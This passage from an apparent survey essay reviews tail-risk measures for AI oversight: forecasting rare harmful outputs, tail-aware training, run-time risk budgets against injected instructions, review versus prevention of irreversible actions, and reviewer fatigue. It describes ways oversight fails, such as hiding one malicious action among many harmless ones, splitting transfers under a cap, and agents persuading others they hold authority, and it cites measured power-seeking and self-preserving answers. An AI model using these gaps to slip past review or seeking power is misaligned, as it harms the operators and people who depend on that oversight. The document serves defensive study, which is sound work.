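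Small tails make published comparisons hard to interpret. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) tested eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models, two of them among the eleven tested, judged the answers for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability, and a logarithmic score combined the four. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, had mean scores of 0.46 and 0.45 and 95% CVaRs of 3.50 and 3.78, so Claude had a slightly better average but a worse tail.

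Each of those tails contains only about 45 prompts, so the difference may be noise. Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate some neighbouring models with this data. The mean and the CVaR also rank the eleven models in the same order, except that this pair swaps places. The results are therefore a reason to report the tail, but they don't show that choosing a model by its average would often have been a mistake.

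### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

An overseer who cannot do enough runs can extrapolate from the runs available. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, observe that a query can be unsafe even if it gets a safe answer. If a query produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, a single attempt will almost certainly miss it, but the probability of harm is still measurable. Their method forecasts the highest such probability among many more queries than the test contained.

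1. Estimate the probability p that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts such a line in the far tail for a broad class of distributions.
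4. For a deployment with n queries, set the share to 1/n and solve for the score: ψ(n) = (ln(1/n) − b) / a.
5. Convert the score back to a probability: p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a one-in-10,000 chance. Between those two points, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. On the fitted line, it falls by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, reaching 6.1 at 10,000 queries and 4.1 at 100,000. The riskiest query in a deployment of 100,000 would then produce a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time, a far higher rate than for any query in the test.

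Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used four versions of Claude from 2024, tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The method's forecasts of the largest probability were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal curve to all the queries instead of a line to the top ten, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

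The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these errors would not matter in practice, because the probabilities were tiny and the average absolute errors were all below 0.02. But a single forecast gives an overseer a rough order of magnitude at best.

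The method did better on a second task. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in different jobs, and asked whether any would lead the model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal curve. Forecasts are most useful when no instructions in the test have pushed the probability above one half, and in those cases the errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18 respectively.

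These tests used the same mix of queries in evaluation and deployment, and changed only the number of queries. Real users change what they ask, and attackers adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment, which would reduce this problem.

For most of the experiments on dangerous information, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because repeatedly sampling whole answers was too expensive. A model can give the same dangerous instructions in many different words, so the shortcut misses most of them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of any answer that a judge model classes as harmful. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful ones more often, then give each answer a weight to correct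 for the alteration:

estimated probability = average of (harmful? 1 or 0) × (probability under the real model / probability under the altered copy)

Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered copy does so once in ten. A sample of 500 answers from the real model would probably contain no harmful ones, while 500 from the altered copy would contain about 50. If the alteration makes every harmful answer more likely by the same factor, each of those 50 has a weight of about 1/1,000. The estimate is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. In tests on five small open models, this technique, known as importance sampling, matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

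Angell and colleagues also show that testing only one answer per query can be misleading. When tested once on each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 attempts at each request, they had given at least one harmful answer to 74% and 64% of the requests, respectively. Harmless-looking rewording could also change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one query may not hold for a paraphrase.

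Angell and colleagues then used estimates from 30% of a set of reworded requests to predict the largest probability among the other 70%, and the predictions fitted well. But the set contained 25 versions of each of 309 requests and was split at random, so nearly every request in the 70% had a close paraphrase in the 30%. Prediction for a new deployment would be harder. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues used it only for single answers, not for agents that take many steps.

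Both forecasting methods estimate the probability of a harmful answer, but not how much damage it would do. An overseer who wants a CVaR in dollars would have to combine these probabilities with a separate estimate of losses.

### When a limit on average harm leaves the tail alone

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding some outcomes and penalising others. Safe reinforcement learning usually maximises average reward while keeping average cost within a budget. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested what this does to the worst 10% of episodes. Their agents were simulated robots, not language models. Some robots had to reach a target among many hazards, and others had to move without exceeding a speed limit. Each violation added to the cost, and the budget was 25 per episode.

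Tetteh and Fleming trained robots with five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks. In 100 test episodes per trained robot, the average cost of the worst 10% was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Mean cost was also over budget in eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task, although the paper's title suggests that the robots were safe on average. The exception had a mean cost of 19 overall and 139 in its worst 10% of episodes, and it earned only about a tenth of the reward that the best algorithms did.

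Stricter constraints did not fix the problem of tail cost in navigation. Tetteh and Fleming tried four other approaches, including a penalty that rose with the cost of the worst recent episodes and a model that predicted tail cost for each action. As the penalties grew, the robots stopped doing the task and their reward fell towards zero, but they still hit hazards and the tail cost stayed above about 130.

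Tetteh and Fleming's own algorithm penalises the CVaR of predicted cost. On three of the four speed-limited tasks, it kept the worst 10% within budget in every training run, and on the fourth it did so in four of five runs. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, its tail cost was 0, compared with 597 for a standard algorithm that limits average cost. It earned 12% less reward, although the standard algorithm's results varied enormously between runs. On a one-legged hopping robot, its tail cost was 1, compared with 97 for the standard algorithm, and it earned more than twice the reward.

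However, the CVaR penalty may not be what made the tails safe. Tetteh and Fleming replaced it with a penalty on mean cost for these two robots, and the tail stayed within budget in every run. Standard algorithms with a stricter limit on average cost also produced safe tails, although they trained only one robot per setting for that comparison. When average cost falls almost to zero, few episodes can have high costs.

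Whether the robot could find behaviour that was both safe and useful seems to have mattered more. HalfCheetah completed every test episode within the cost budget and still earned a high reward. In one navigation task, only 7% of episodes were within budget. Tetteh and Fleming caution that every controllable task involved speed limits and every uncontrollable one involved navigation, so some other difference between the two groups could explain the result. Still, if an overseer finds that no setting gives a safe tail without making the agent useless, they probably need to change the task, since changing the risk measure may not help.

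### Training agents to check before acting

Language-model agents face a similar choice when a shortcut usually works. An agent asked to free disk space can delete files immediately or first check whether anyone needs them. Checking takes a little effort every time, but skipping the check occasionally causes severe damage. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeTask, a set of 1,295 such tasks in which the user's request is harmless but about 12% of episodes contain a hidden hazard.

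They compared two ways of training three small open models. GRPO, a common method, has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts with above-average reward. Tail-aware post-training (TAP) gives more weight to the worst attempts. It uses the entropic measure rather than CVaR, so attempt i has a weight proportional to exp(−2zᵢ), where zᵢ is its reward in standard deviations from the group's average. If one attempt in eight ends badly and the other seven all earn the same higher reward, the bad one gets 98% of the weight, compared with 12.5% in a plain average.

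| Model | Harm before training | Harm after GRPO | Harm after TAP | Completion after GRPO | Completion after TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 66.5% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 81.6% | 98.9% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 56.9% | 99.5% | 94.8% |

Harm is the share of hazardous episodes in which the agent does damage, and completion is the share of hazard-free episodes in which it finishes the task. GRPO made all three models more dangerous than before training, while TAP made them safer and lowered completion by at most five percentage points. On a second benchmark, TAP eliminated harm for Qwen3-8B, and completion was 95%, compared with 86% under GRPO. For OLMo-3-7B on that benchmark, harm fell from 86% to 28%, but completion fell by ten percentage points.

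Even after TAP, the agents did damage in 57% to 82% of hazardous SafeTask episodes. They are safer than the alternatives but still far too unsafe to delete files without supervision.

Dong and colleagues also tried keeping the average and multiplying the penalties for harm by eight, but GRPO still left harm at 94% or more. This is partly because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. In the example with one bad attempt in eight, the bad attempt is always 2.65 standard deviations below average, however large the penalty. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a larger penalty could have worked with unscaled rewards. The experiment therefore shows that TAP beats a widely used training method, but not that every method based on the average would fail.

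Adding a limit on the average rate of harm made little difference on SafeTask, where harm stayed at 97% or more. Stricter average limits had worked for Tetteh and Fleming's speed-limited robots, so whether such a limit protects the tail appears to depend on the task and the training method.

### A tail budget at run time

An overseer can also limit tail risk without retraining the model. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before each step of an agent's work. The system samples several possible outcomes of the proposed action, scores the risk of each, and combines the scores into a spectral measure that gives the most weight to the worst outcomes. It then compares the result with the remaining risk budget for the whole task. If the action would exceed the budget, the system blocks it and the agent must propose another. If repeated attempts fail, the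 agent stops with a safe default response.

Because all the steps share one budget, a series of slightly risky actions can use it up even if each would pass a separate check. The overseer can also trade safety against usefulness directly by adjusting the budget, since a larger one lets through more steps, both harmless and harmful.

Pan and colleagues tested the defence with four models on a benchmark of hostile instructions. They also replaced the tail measure with a plain average, and in another version gave all the outcomes in the tail equal weight, which is close to CVaR. Averaged over the four models, the results for instructions placed directly in the agent's input were:

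| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.9% | 61.8% |
| Defence using average risk | 78.9% | 58.9% |
| Defence using equal weights in the tail | 62.5% | 55.2% |
| Full defence | 45.2% | 63.6% |

When it used average risk, the defence was no better than having none, while the full version cut successful attacks by about 40% without reducing the number of completed tasks. On another benchmark, AgentDojo, GPT-5.2 completed 76.4% of tasks with the defence and 76.9% without it, and successful attacks fell from 6.8% to 1.4%.

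The comparison between measures is harder to interpret than it looks. For the same sampled outcomes, the average is never higher than the tail measure, so with the same budget it would let more steps through. A fairer test would lower the budget for the average until both versions blocked the same number of harmless steps. Letting more steps through should also have allowed the agent to complete more tasks, but the version using average risk completed fewer, so something besides the measure may have differed.

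The defence also has a sampling problem. If it samples ten possible outcomes and uses a 95% cutoff, the tail contains only one of them, so the tail measure is simply the worst outcome sampled. About 99% of such sets of ten would miss a one-in-1,000 disaster, so the check depends on the scoring rules flagging a dangerous action even when its sampled outcomes look harmless.

### How the objective changed a program

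The objective can shape the code that a model writes as well as the model's own actions. In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 design rules for allocating computer resources. They kept the model, data and search budget fixed and changed only the score that the model tried to improve. The harm here is poor performance, not a safety failure.

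In one task, requests for processing time arrive one by one, and the program must accept or reject each without knowing how many more will come. The existing rule accepts requests in order until the machine is full. When programs were scored on average performance, the model wrote ones that kept rejecting low-value requests to save capacity for better ones. This worked well for long streams of requests, but in short streams the better requests never came and capacity went unused. When programs were scored on the 95% CVaR of the difference from the existing rule, the model wrote ones that limited how many requests they rejected early on.

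| Task | Average objective: mean improvement | Average objective: cost change in worst 5% | CVaR objective: mean improvement | CVaR objective: cost change in worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting requests | 29.8% | +9.2% | 12.3% | −6.0% |
| Packing virtual machines | about 7.5% | −3.9% | 8.5% | −4.9% |
| Placing servers | 4.7% | +0.7% | 7.8% | −0.6% |

A negative cost change means that the new program beat the existing rule even in the 5% of cases where it did worst relative to that rule. In the task of accepting requests, protecting the tail reduced the average improvement by more than half. In the other two tasks, the CVaR objective did better on both measures. No objective can beat a perfect search for the best average on the cases that search optimises, so the CVaR objective must have either helped an imperfect search or produced programs that worked better on new data. With only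 five runs per objective, chance may also have contributed.

Other changes were less effective. Adding difficult test cases while still scoring the average raised the mean improvement in the request task to 39%, but made the worst 5% even worse, at +12.2%. Scoring the 95th percentile (VaR) gave the same mean improvement as CVaR but a smaller gain in the tail, 4.1% instead of 6.0%. Karimi and colleagues also tried minimising the largest shortfall found on small problems, but this worst case was a poor guide to performance on large ones. On large problems in another packing task, the resulting programs did worse than the existing rule in 11% of cases, compared with 0.08% for the CVaR programs.

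If the CVaR of the difference in cost on identical cases (new program minus old) is negative, the new program must have both a lower mean cost and a lower CVaR than the old one, because CVaR is subadditive and never smaller than the mean. An overseer could use the same test to compare two safeguards in identical simulated years.

Passing the test is sufficient but not necessary for lowering the CVaR of total harm. In the opening example's invented population, segmentation causes 5 million dollars more harm than spot checks in an ordinary year and 145 million less in a failure year. The 95% CVaR of the difference is +5 million, so segmentation fails the test, even though it lowers the CVaR of total harm from 85 to 30 million. Karimi and colleagues needed about 28,000 cases per task to certify an improvement with 99% confidence. They succeeded in 24 of 35 runs across seven tasks, but in none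 of the five runs on one task.

Protecting the tail does not always reduce average performance in language models either. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained the very small model Pythia-70M to improve either its worst 10% or its worst 90% of answers. When the task was to write positive film reviews, training on the worst 10% led to a higher score on the worst 20% of answers (0.66 against 0.29) but a slightly lower score on the worst 80% (0.79 against 0.89). The second gap is well within the variation between runs. When the task was to avoid harmful answers, training on the worst 10% was better on both measures.

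Liu and colleagues also trained a single model with an adjustable risk level, which performed almost as well as models trained separately for each level. An overseer could therefore make the model more cautious in medical advice than in casual conversation, without maintaining two models.

The clearest losses in the average result came where a gamble usually paid off, as when a program held out for better requests. Before choosing an objective, an overseer can check for such gambles by asking whether the action with the best average result also occasionally goes badly wrong.

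### From one agent's tail to a population's

Nearly all of these experiments measure a single model, agent or workflow. An overseer cannot work out a population's tail harm from tests of single agents without also knowing how often the agents fail together, as the earlier examples of common failures showed.

The forecasting methods have the same limitation, because they assume that the queries in a deployment are independent draws, but agents that pass messages to each other can repeat one query many times. In the earlier example, the riskiest of 100,000 queries had a 1.7% chance of a harmful answer. If one agent forwarded that query to 100,000 others running the same model, about 1,700 of them would give a harmful answer. A forecast that assumes independent users would count that query only once.

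Training each agent against its own tail may not protect the population either. If TAP teaches every copy of a model to rely on the same verification tool, each copy becomes safer, but a fault in that tool could make them all fail together. To train against this, developers would have to calculate the reward from the harm the whole group causes.

The *Safety-Contract Graph* experiment with network-defence agents is a step in this direction because it measured the worst 10% of episodes for whole teams. But its teams defended one simulated network, which is very different from thousands of agents that belong to different companies. Measuring a population's tail directly also makes the sampling problem worse, because each observation is a complete run of the population. Getting 50 observations of the worst 5% requires 1,000 simulations of every agent and the connections between them.

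## Review, reversal and prevention under each target

To reduce tail harm, reviewers can stop a harmful action before it takes effect, and engineers can make actions reversible or remove the agent's ability to take them. Nagaraj and Lee compare these methods for a single agent and find that review and reversal can satisfy a limit on VaR but never the same limit on CVaR. This result depends on an assumption about review that holds for only some real actions.

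### Three factors that rise together

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the loan lost in a default, and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this formula to agents:

expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the share that is never repaired. The repaired share is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. If those chances are 90% and 80%, the operator repairs 72% of the harm on average, and 28% remains. Reach is the number of accounts, records or dollars the action can affect, including through permissions that the agent holds but rarely uses.

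Review lowers the first factor, while reversal lowers the second and can also limit the third. Prevention sets the first factor to zero for a whole class of actions.

An attack raises all three factors at once, which is why multiplying their separate averages understated the harm from the simulated customer-operations agent described earlier. With 12 steps per session at which the agent could do harm, and 3% of sessions under attack, the parameters give these values:

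| | Ordinary session | Attacked session | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one harmful action | 4.7% | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| Share of harm not recovered | 15% | 75% | 16.8% |
| Reach | 1 | 2.5 | 1.045 |
| Product of the three | 0.007 | 1.70 | 0.058 |

Multiplying the three averages gives 0.013, less than a quarter of the true average product, 0.058. The full simulation also includes irreversible transfers, which narrow the gap to 838 versus 1,775 dollars per session, the figures given earlier. The 99.9% VaR is 210 times the true mean.

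### The same limit under four targets

Nagaraj and Lee then add safeguards to the simulation. Reviewers inspect the most suspicious actions, up to their capacity, and block 90% of the harmful ones they inspect. Reversal raises the recovered share and reduces reach. But some harmful actions are irreversible external transfers, with a median loss of 80,000 dollars. The operator wants to keep financial harm per session below 2,500 dollars.

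| Measure limited to 2,500 dollars | Value with no safeguards | What meets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1,775 | Nothing further |
| 99% VaR | about 17,000 | About one unit each of review and reversal |
| 99% CVaR | about 166,000 | No amount of review and reversal |
| Worst case | above 50,000 | Complete prevention of irreversible transfers, plus a cap on other losses |

The VaR and CVaR results come from the simulation, and the other two rows follow from its parameters.

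Review can reduce irreversible transfers only to about 6.6 per 10,000 sessions. The 99% VaR does not reflect losses that occur in fewer than one session in 100, so it falls below the limit once the more common losses are under control. The 99% CVaR averages the losses in the worst 100 of every 10,000 sessions, and about 6.6 of those sessions contain an irreversible transfer. If each transfer costs at least 50,000 dollars, these sessions alone add at least 3,300 dollars to the CVaR, which is enough to exceed the limit.

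At a rate of 6.6 in 10,000 sessions, an operator with a million sessions a year would have about 660 irreversible events. The simulation's separate tolerance of one such event per 1,000 sessions would permit 1,000 of them. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a limit on the probability per session is no real safeguard at this volume.

The unit of measurement matters because these events are rare in any one session but happen regularly across the population each year. If sessions fail independently, the yearly count will usually be within about 50 of 660. An overseer who tracked only the population's mean annual harm would see these events, but one who checked the 99% VaR of each session would miss them.

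### Why prevention becomes necessary

Nagaraj and Lee prove a more general version in a simplified model. In it, review and reversal reduce recoverable harm exponentially, so enough of either can meet any limit on that harm. Neither affects irreversible actions. Their three-step proof assumes that an irreversible action occurs in a session with probability p and causes at least θ in harm.

1. Harm in a session is at least θ if the irreversible action occurs, and at least zero otherwise.
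2. CVaR cannot fall when harm rises, so the CVaR of total harm is at least θ times the share of the tail in which the action occurs.
3. If p is at most 1 − τ, all the sessions with an irreversible action fit into the tail and make up p/(1 − τ) of it. If p is larger, they fill the tail completely.

Therefore, however much review and reversal the overseer buys,

CVaR(τ) ≥ θ × min(1, p / (1 − τ))

With θ = 50,000 dollars, τ = 0.99 and p = 0.594%, the highest rate in any attack scenario, the bound is about 29,700 dollars, or 12 times the limit. The CVaR from irreversible transfers in the simulation is higher, at about 148,000 dollars, because most transfers cost more than the minimum. This implies an average loss of about 250,000 dollars per transfer.

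An overseer can calculate the bound before designing any safeguards, because it depends only on the smallest irreversible loss and its probability. If the bound exceeds the limit, review and reversal alone cannot meet that limit under these assumptions.

Nagaraj and Lee search for the cheapest acceptable combination of review, reversal and prevention, with prevention costing 4 per unit, review 1 and reversal 1.2. The cheapest solution still makes 99.1% of the irreversible class impossible, and prevention accounts for 45% of the total cost. A limit of one irreversible event per 1,000 sessions would require making only 90.4% of the class impossible, so the CVaR limit is stricter here. With a smaller minimum loss, the limit on irreversible events could be the stricter one.

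### When review can intercept the action

In the first simulation, review can stop an irreversible action, although the proof assumes it cannot. More review lowers the chance of an irreversible transfer to below one in 1,000, and reversal is the only measure that does not affect that chance.

Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review stops a share q of irreversible actions, the bound shrinks by a factor of 1 − q. At q = 90%, the bound is about 2,970 dollars, just above the limit. Once q exceeds about 92%, the bound falls below the limit and no longer proves that prevention is necessary. But the bound is conservative because it uses the smallest possible loss. With the simulated figure of 148,000 dollars, review would have to stop at least 98.3% of irreversible actions to meet the limit.

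At that point, blocking 98.3% of these actions through review lowers the CVaR by as much as making 98.3% of them impossible. The practical issue is which safeguard can be that reliable during an attack. Reviewers can miss a disguised request, and engineers can leave a harmful route open, for instance by capping each transfer at 50,000 dollars but letting an agent send ten transfers of 49,000.

Whether review can intercept an action often depends less on the action than on how the system carries it out:

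| Action | Review comes too late if | Review can stop it if |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | it settles as soon as the agent issues it | the bank holds it until someone approves it |
| Email or data export | the agent sends it directly | the agent can only prepare a draft |
| Deletion of a live database | the agent holds the credentials | a second person has to run the command |
| Trade | the agent's order goes straight to the exchange | a trader has to release the order |
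| Medical triage advice | staff act on it before anyone checks it | a clinician has to sign it off |

Nagaraj and Lee classify the arrangements in the last column inconsistently. They list approval gates for coding agents under review, but count a clinician's mandatory sign-off as prevention because the agent cannot complete the action itself. They also count confirmation steps and settlement delays as prevention. This wider definition makes the theorem harder to dispute but less informative, because the theorem then requires only that no agent can complete an irreversible action alone. The remaining harm depends on how carefully people approve the agents' requests.

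### Irreversible harm in a population

The population version adds a common shock. Let g be the share of agents exposed to the shock, p its probability, φ the chance that an exposed agent takes the irreversible action during it, and φ₀ the chance at other times. Prevention removes a share c of the increase from φ₀ to φ. In a large population, the CVaR of average harm per agent is

CVaR(τ) = θφ₀ + θ × g(1 − c) × (φ − φ₀) × p / (1 − τ)

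With θ = 1, φ = 0.5, φ₀ = 0.01, p = 0.03, τ = 0.95 and every agent exposed, this is 0.01 + 0.49 × 0.6 = 0.304. Prevention (a higher c) and exposing a smaller share of the agents (a lower g) both lower this value, but adding agents or detection after the event does not. The two are interchangeable in the formula, so moving half the agents to a model that the shock does not reach has the same effect as setting c to 0.5.

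The value of fixing everyday failures, by contrast, depends heavily on the target:

| | Mean | 95% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.0247 | 0.304 |
| Halve the everyday failure rate φ₀ | 0.0199 | 0.302 |
| Halve the exposed share g, or prevent half the increase | 0.0174 | 0.157 |

Halving everyday failures reduces mean harm by about two-thirds as much as halving exposure does, but it barely reduces CVaR. If it cost half as much as halving exposure, an overseer would be right to do it first when the target is mean harm, but not when the target is CVaR.

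When agents can persuade each other, reducing the initial exposure may not be enough. Nagaraj and Lee consider messages that spread exposure, for example by convincing another agent that it has authority to make a transfer. If the branching ratio is 2, about 80% of agents end up exposed even when very few start out exposed, and the CVaR cannot fall below about 0.244 without prevention. The overseer then has a third option, restricting who can send messages to whom.

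### Can monitoring stop an irreversible action?

Nagaraj and Lee make a parallel claim about monitors that watch agents as they run. If irreversible actions occur at a constant rate Λ, the probability of at least one in a period of length T is

1 − exp(−ΛT)

If irreversible actions occur once every ten years on average, the probability of at least one in any given year is 9.5%. In the model, this probability is the same for any number of monitors, any alarm threshold and any checking schedule. This is because the model assumes that an irreversible action takes no time, so a monitor cannot detect it and respond before it is complete, and that nothing the monitors do changes how often such actions occur.

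The first assumption fails if there is a delay before the action becomes final. In one worked example, monitors check a trading agent every 0.1 seconds and take about 3.5 seconds on average to detect a harmful change and another 0.05 seconds to respond. Monitors that fast could usually stop a payment that took a minute to settle. If they checked only every 30 seconds, detection would take about 17 minutes, and the payment would already have settled. The benefit therefore depends on both the settlement delay and the monitor's speed, although Nagaraj and Lee attribute it to the delay, which they classify as prevention.

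The second assumption is more doubtful because many harmful actions have warning signs. In the first simulation, an attack makes an irreversible transfer at least 20 times as likely. Suppose a monitor recognised the attack and shut the agent down after three of the session's 12 steps. If irreversible transfers were spread evenly over the steps, this would avoid three-quarters of them in attacked sessions, even if the monitor were too slow to stop a transfer once it had begun. The impossibility result is convincing for an irreversible action that comes without warning, such as a sudden bad order from an agent that had been behaving normally, but it is a poor reason to give up on monitoring for attacks.

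### What prevention costs

In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the price per unit of prevention does not depend on how useful the forbidden actions were. For example, barring an agent from transferring money stops it from stealing money but also from paying suppliers.

The earlier figures show roughly how much usefulness an overseer would give up under each target. After review, 6.6 irreversible transfers remain per 10,000 sessions. At an average of 250,000 dollars each, they cost 165 dollars per session. An overseer who minimised mean harm, and counted lost usefulness as a harm, would ban transfers only if the lost usefulness were worth less than 165 dollars per session. An overseer who minimised the 99% CVaR of each session would accept a loss of up to 100 times as much, or about 16,500 dollars, because CVaR divides the contribution of these events by 0.01.

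Over a million sessions, this would mean giving up as much as $16.5 billion of useful work to avoid $165 million of expected harm. Few operators would accept that trade. The problem lies more in applying CVaR to each session than in CVaR itself. If the sessions are independent, the CVaR of the year's total harm is not far above its mean, and an overseer who targeted it would pay only a little more than one who minimised the mean. Paying much more would be reasonable if one faulty update or one attacker could cause hundreds of transfers in the same week.

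Prevention can be narrower than a complete ban. Nagaraj and Lee suggest sending large irrevocable transfers through a separate process with its own authorisation, which the agent cannot control. The agent can still pay ordinary invoices, and the main drawbacks are delay and staff time on the largest payments. For a coding agent, the equivalent is read-only access to live systems. These restrictions are much less disruptive than removing the agent's access to payments or code altogether, but a person often still has to make the final decision.

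### Reviewers who tire

A human reviewer's catch rate falls when there is too much to review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this for a coding agent. The dataset contains 125 proposed actions, of which 42 are safe, 52 need approval and 31 should be blocked. A guard made of fixed rules and a language model scores each action's risk, and any action above a threshold goes to a human reviewer.

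The simulated reviewer is perfect for the first C actions. Its reliability then drops by two percentage points with each further action until it reaches 20%. A reviewer with C = 25, for example, reaches that minimum after 65 actions.

| Actions reviewed before fatigue begins | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the guard escalates everything |
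|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything to the reviewer is worse than sending about two-thirds of it, because safe actions use up attention that the dangerous ones need. Turan acknowledges that this result comes from the assumed fatigue curve, not from measurements of real people. The miss rates are high partly because the guard is weak. It could catch every dangerous action only by escalating nearly all the safe ones too.

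The guard minimises the average penalty over all actions, with a penalty for allowing an action that should be blocked 50 times as large as the penalty for a false alarm. If the reviewer never tires, the policy with the lowest average penalty is to escalate almost everything. The fatigue results do not use these penalties, and they give a missed package installation the same weight as a missed database deletion.

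Under a CVaR target, the reviewer should examine the actions with the largest possible losses first and most carefully. If the guard could identify the 31 actions that should be blocked and escalate only those, a reviewer with C = 25 would catch about 98.6% of them. The other 52 dangerous actions would go through without review, which would be a poor policy if all dangerous actions did equal harm but a good one if nearly all the tail harm came from the 31. To do this, the guard would have to rank actions by potential loss, and its scores in this test were far too inaccurate for that.

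Attackers can exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with C = 25, a cautious policy that escalates 88% of routine actions lets the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A policy that escalates 26% stops the attack until there are about 100 harmless actions. By 250 harmless actions, both policies fail about 80% of the time. Such attacks may be too rare to affect the mean much, so the extra protection from escalating less matters most to an overseer with a tail target.

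Real reviewers' performance may also decline over months, not just within a shift. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review evidence that people who repeatedly approve agents' requests stop reading them closely, and that skills fade when automation does most of the work. Experienced developers who oversaw coding agents tended to assume code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions.

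Loss of skill is especially damaging under a tail target. Reviewers who see common errors every day stay in practice at catching them, but may never have seen the failure that matters most. Their catch rate on everyday errors will then overstate how well they catch rare, severe ones. Overseers could test for this by occasionally inserting a simulated dangerous request and recording whether the reviewer stops it.

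### Where scarce review should go

Most rules for allocating review aim at average quality. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, derives one by minimising the total burden of oversight while keeping average quality above a target. If s is the agent's success rate before correction, the amount of work of each type that agents should handle under review is proportional to

s × √(s(1 − s))

The allocation peaks at a success rate of s = 0.75. Reviewing a very weak agent achieves little because most of its output needs redoing, and reviewing a very strong one rarely finds an error. At a success rate of 99.9%, the allocation is about a tenth of the peak.

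The formula does not include how much harm an error causes. An agent that formats reports with 75% accuracy would get ten times the weight of one that sends payments with 99.9% accuracy, even if a bad payment did a million times as much harm as a badly formatted report. With a CVaR target, the weight would have to reflect how much a review is expected to reduce harm in the worst outcomes.

An invented example shows how the allocation changes. Each day, agents process 100 refunds and 25 large transfers. Each refund has a 10% chance of a $500 error, and each transfer has a 0.1% chance of a $40,000 fraud. All errors are independent, and reviewers can check 25 items a day without missing anything.

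| Dollars a day | Mean | 95% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Review 25 refunds | 4,750 | about 25,000 |
| Review all 25 transfers | 5,000 | about 8,300 |

An overseer who minimises the mean loss checks refunds, because each has an expected loss of 50 dollars, compared with 40 for a transfer. An overseer who minimises the daily CVaR checks transfers and accepts a slightly higher average loss. Reviewers who check transfers will hardly ever find a fraud, so their work will look unproductive.

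Azevedo also calculates how much review a quality target requires:

share reviewed ≥ (target − s) / ((1 − s) × catch rate)

If an agent is right 55% of the time and reviewers catch 65% of its errors, they would have to check 85% of all output to reach a target of 80% correct. If fatigue from reviewing that much lowered their catch rate below about 56%, even checking everything would not reach the target, and the operator would need a better agent or a narrower task.

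Good review can also make a weak agent look reliable. In another of Azevedo's examples, an agent succeeds 66.7% of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, so the final output is right 90% of the time. An overseer who looks only at the final output may give the agent more freedom than its own success rate justifies, and will find this out when overloaded reviewers miss more errors. Azevedo therefore recommends basing an agent's permissions on its results before correction.

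Where several agents depend on one source, targeting average harm can again direct oversight to the wrong place. In a simulated workflow with two branches that share a source and later merge, the shared source reduces average quality by less than 1%, but when it fails, quality at the merge drops by 29%. Azevedo recommends correcting errors at the source as well as at the merge. A tail target leads to the same choice, because an error caught at the source cannot reach both branches.

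The hardest case for human review is a shared failure that produces a surge of requests. Reid and colleagues' list of multi-agent failures includes oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene. Suppose a reviewer follows Turan's fatigue curve with C = 25, and normally handles 20 requests a day and misses nothing. On 2% of days, a faulty update causes 200 requests, and the reviewer catches only 38% of the harmful ones. The average daily catch rate is still almost 99%, so an overseer who looked at the average would see no need for more staff. An overseer with a tail target would pay for reserve reviewers who are idle on most days, or have the agents stop automatically when the queue grows too long.

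## Taxes, audits, circuit breakers and diversity in simulations

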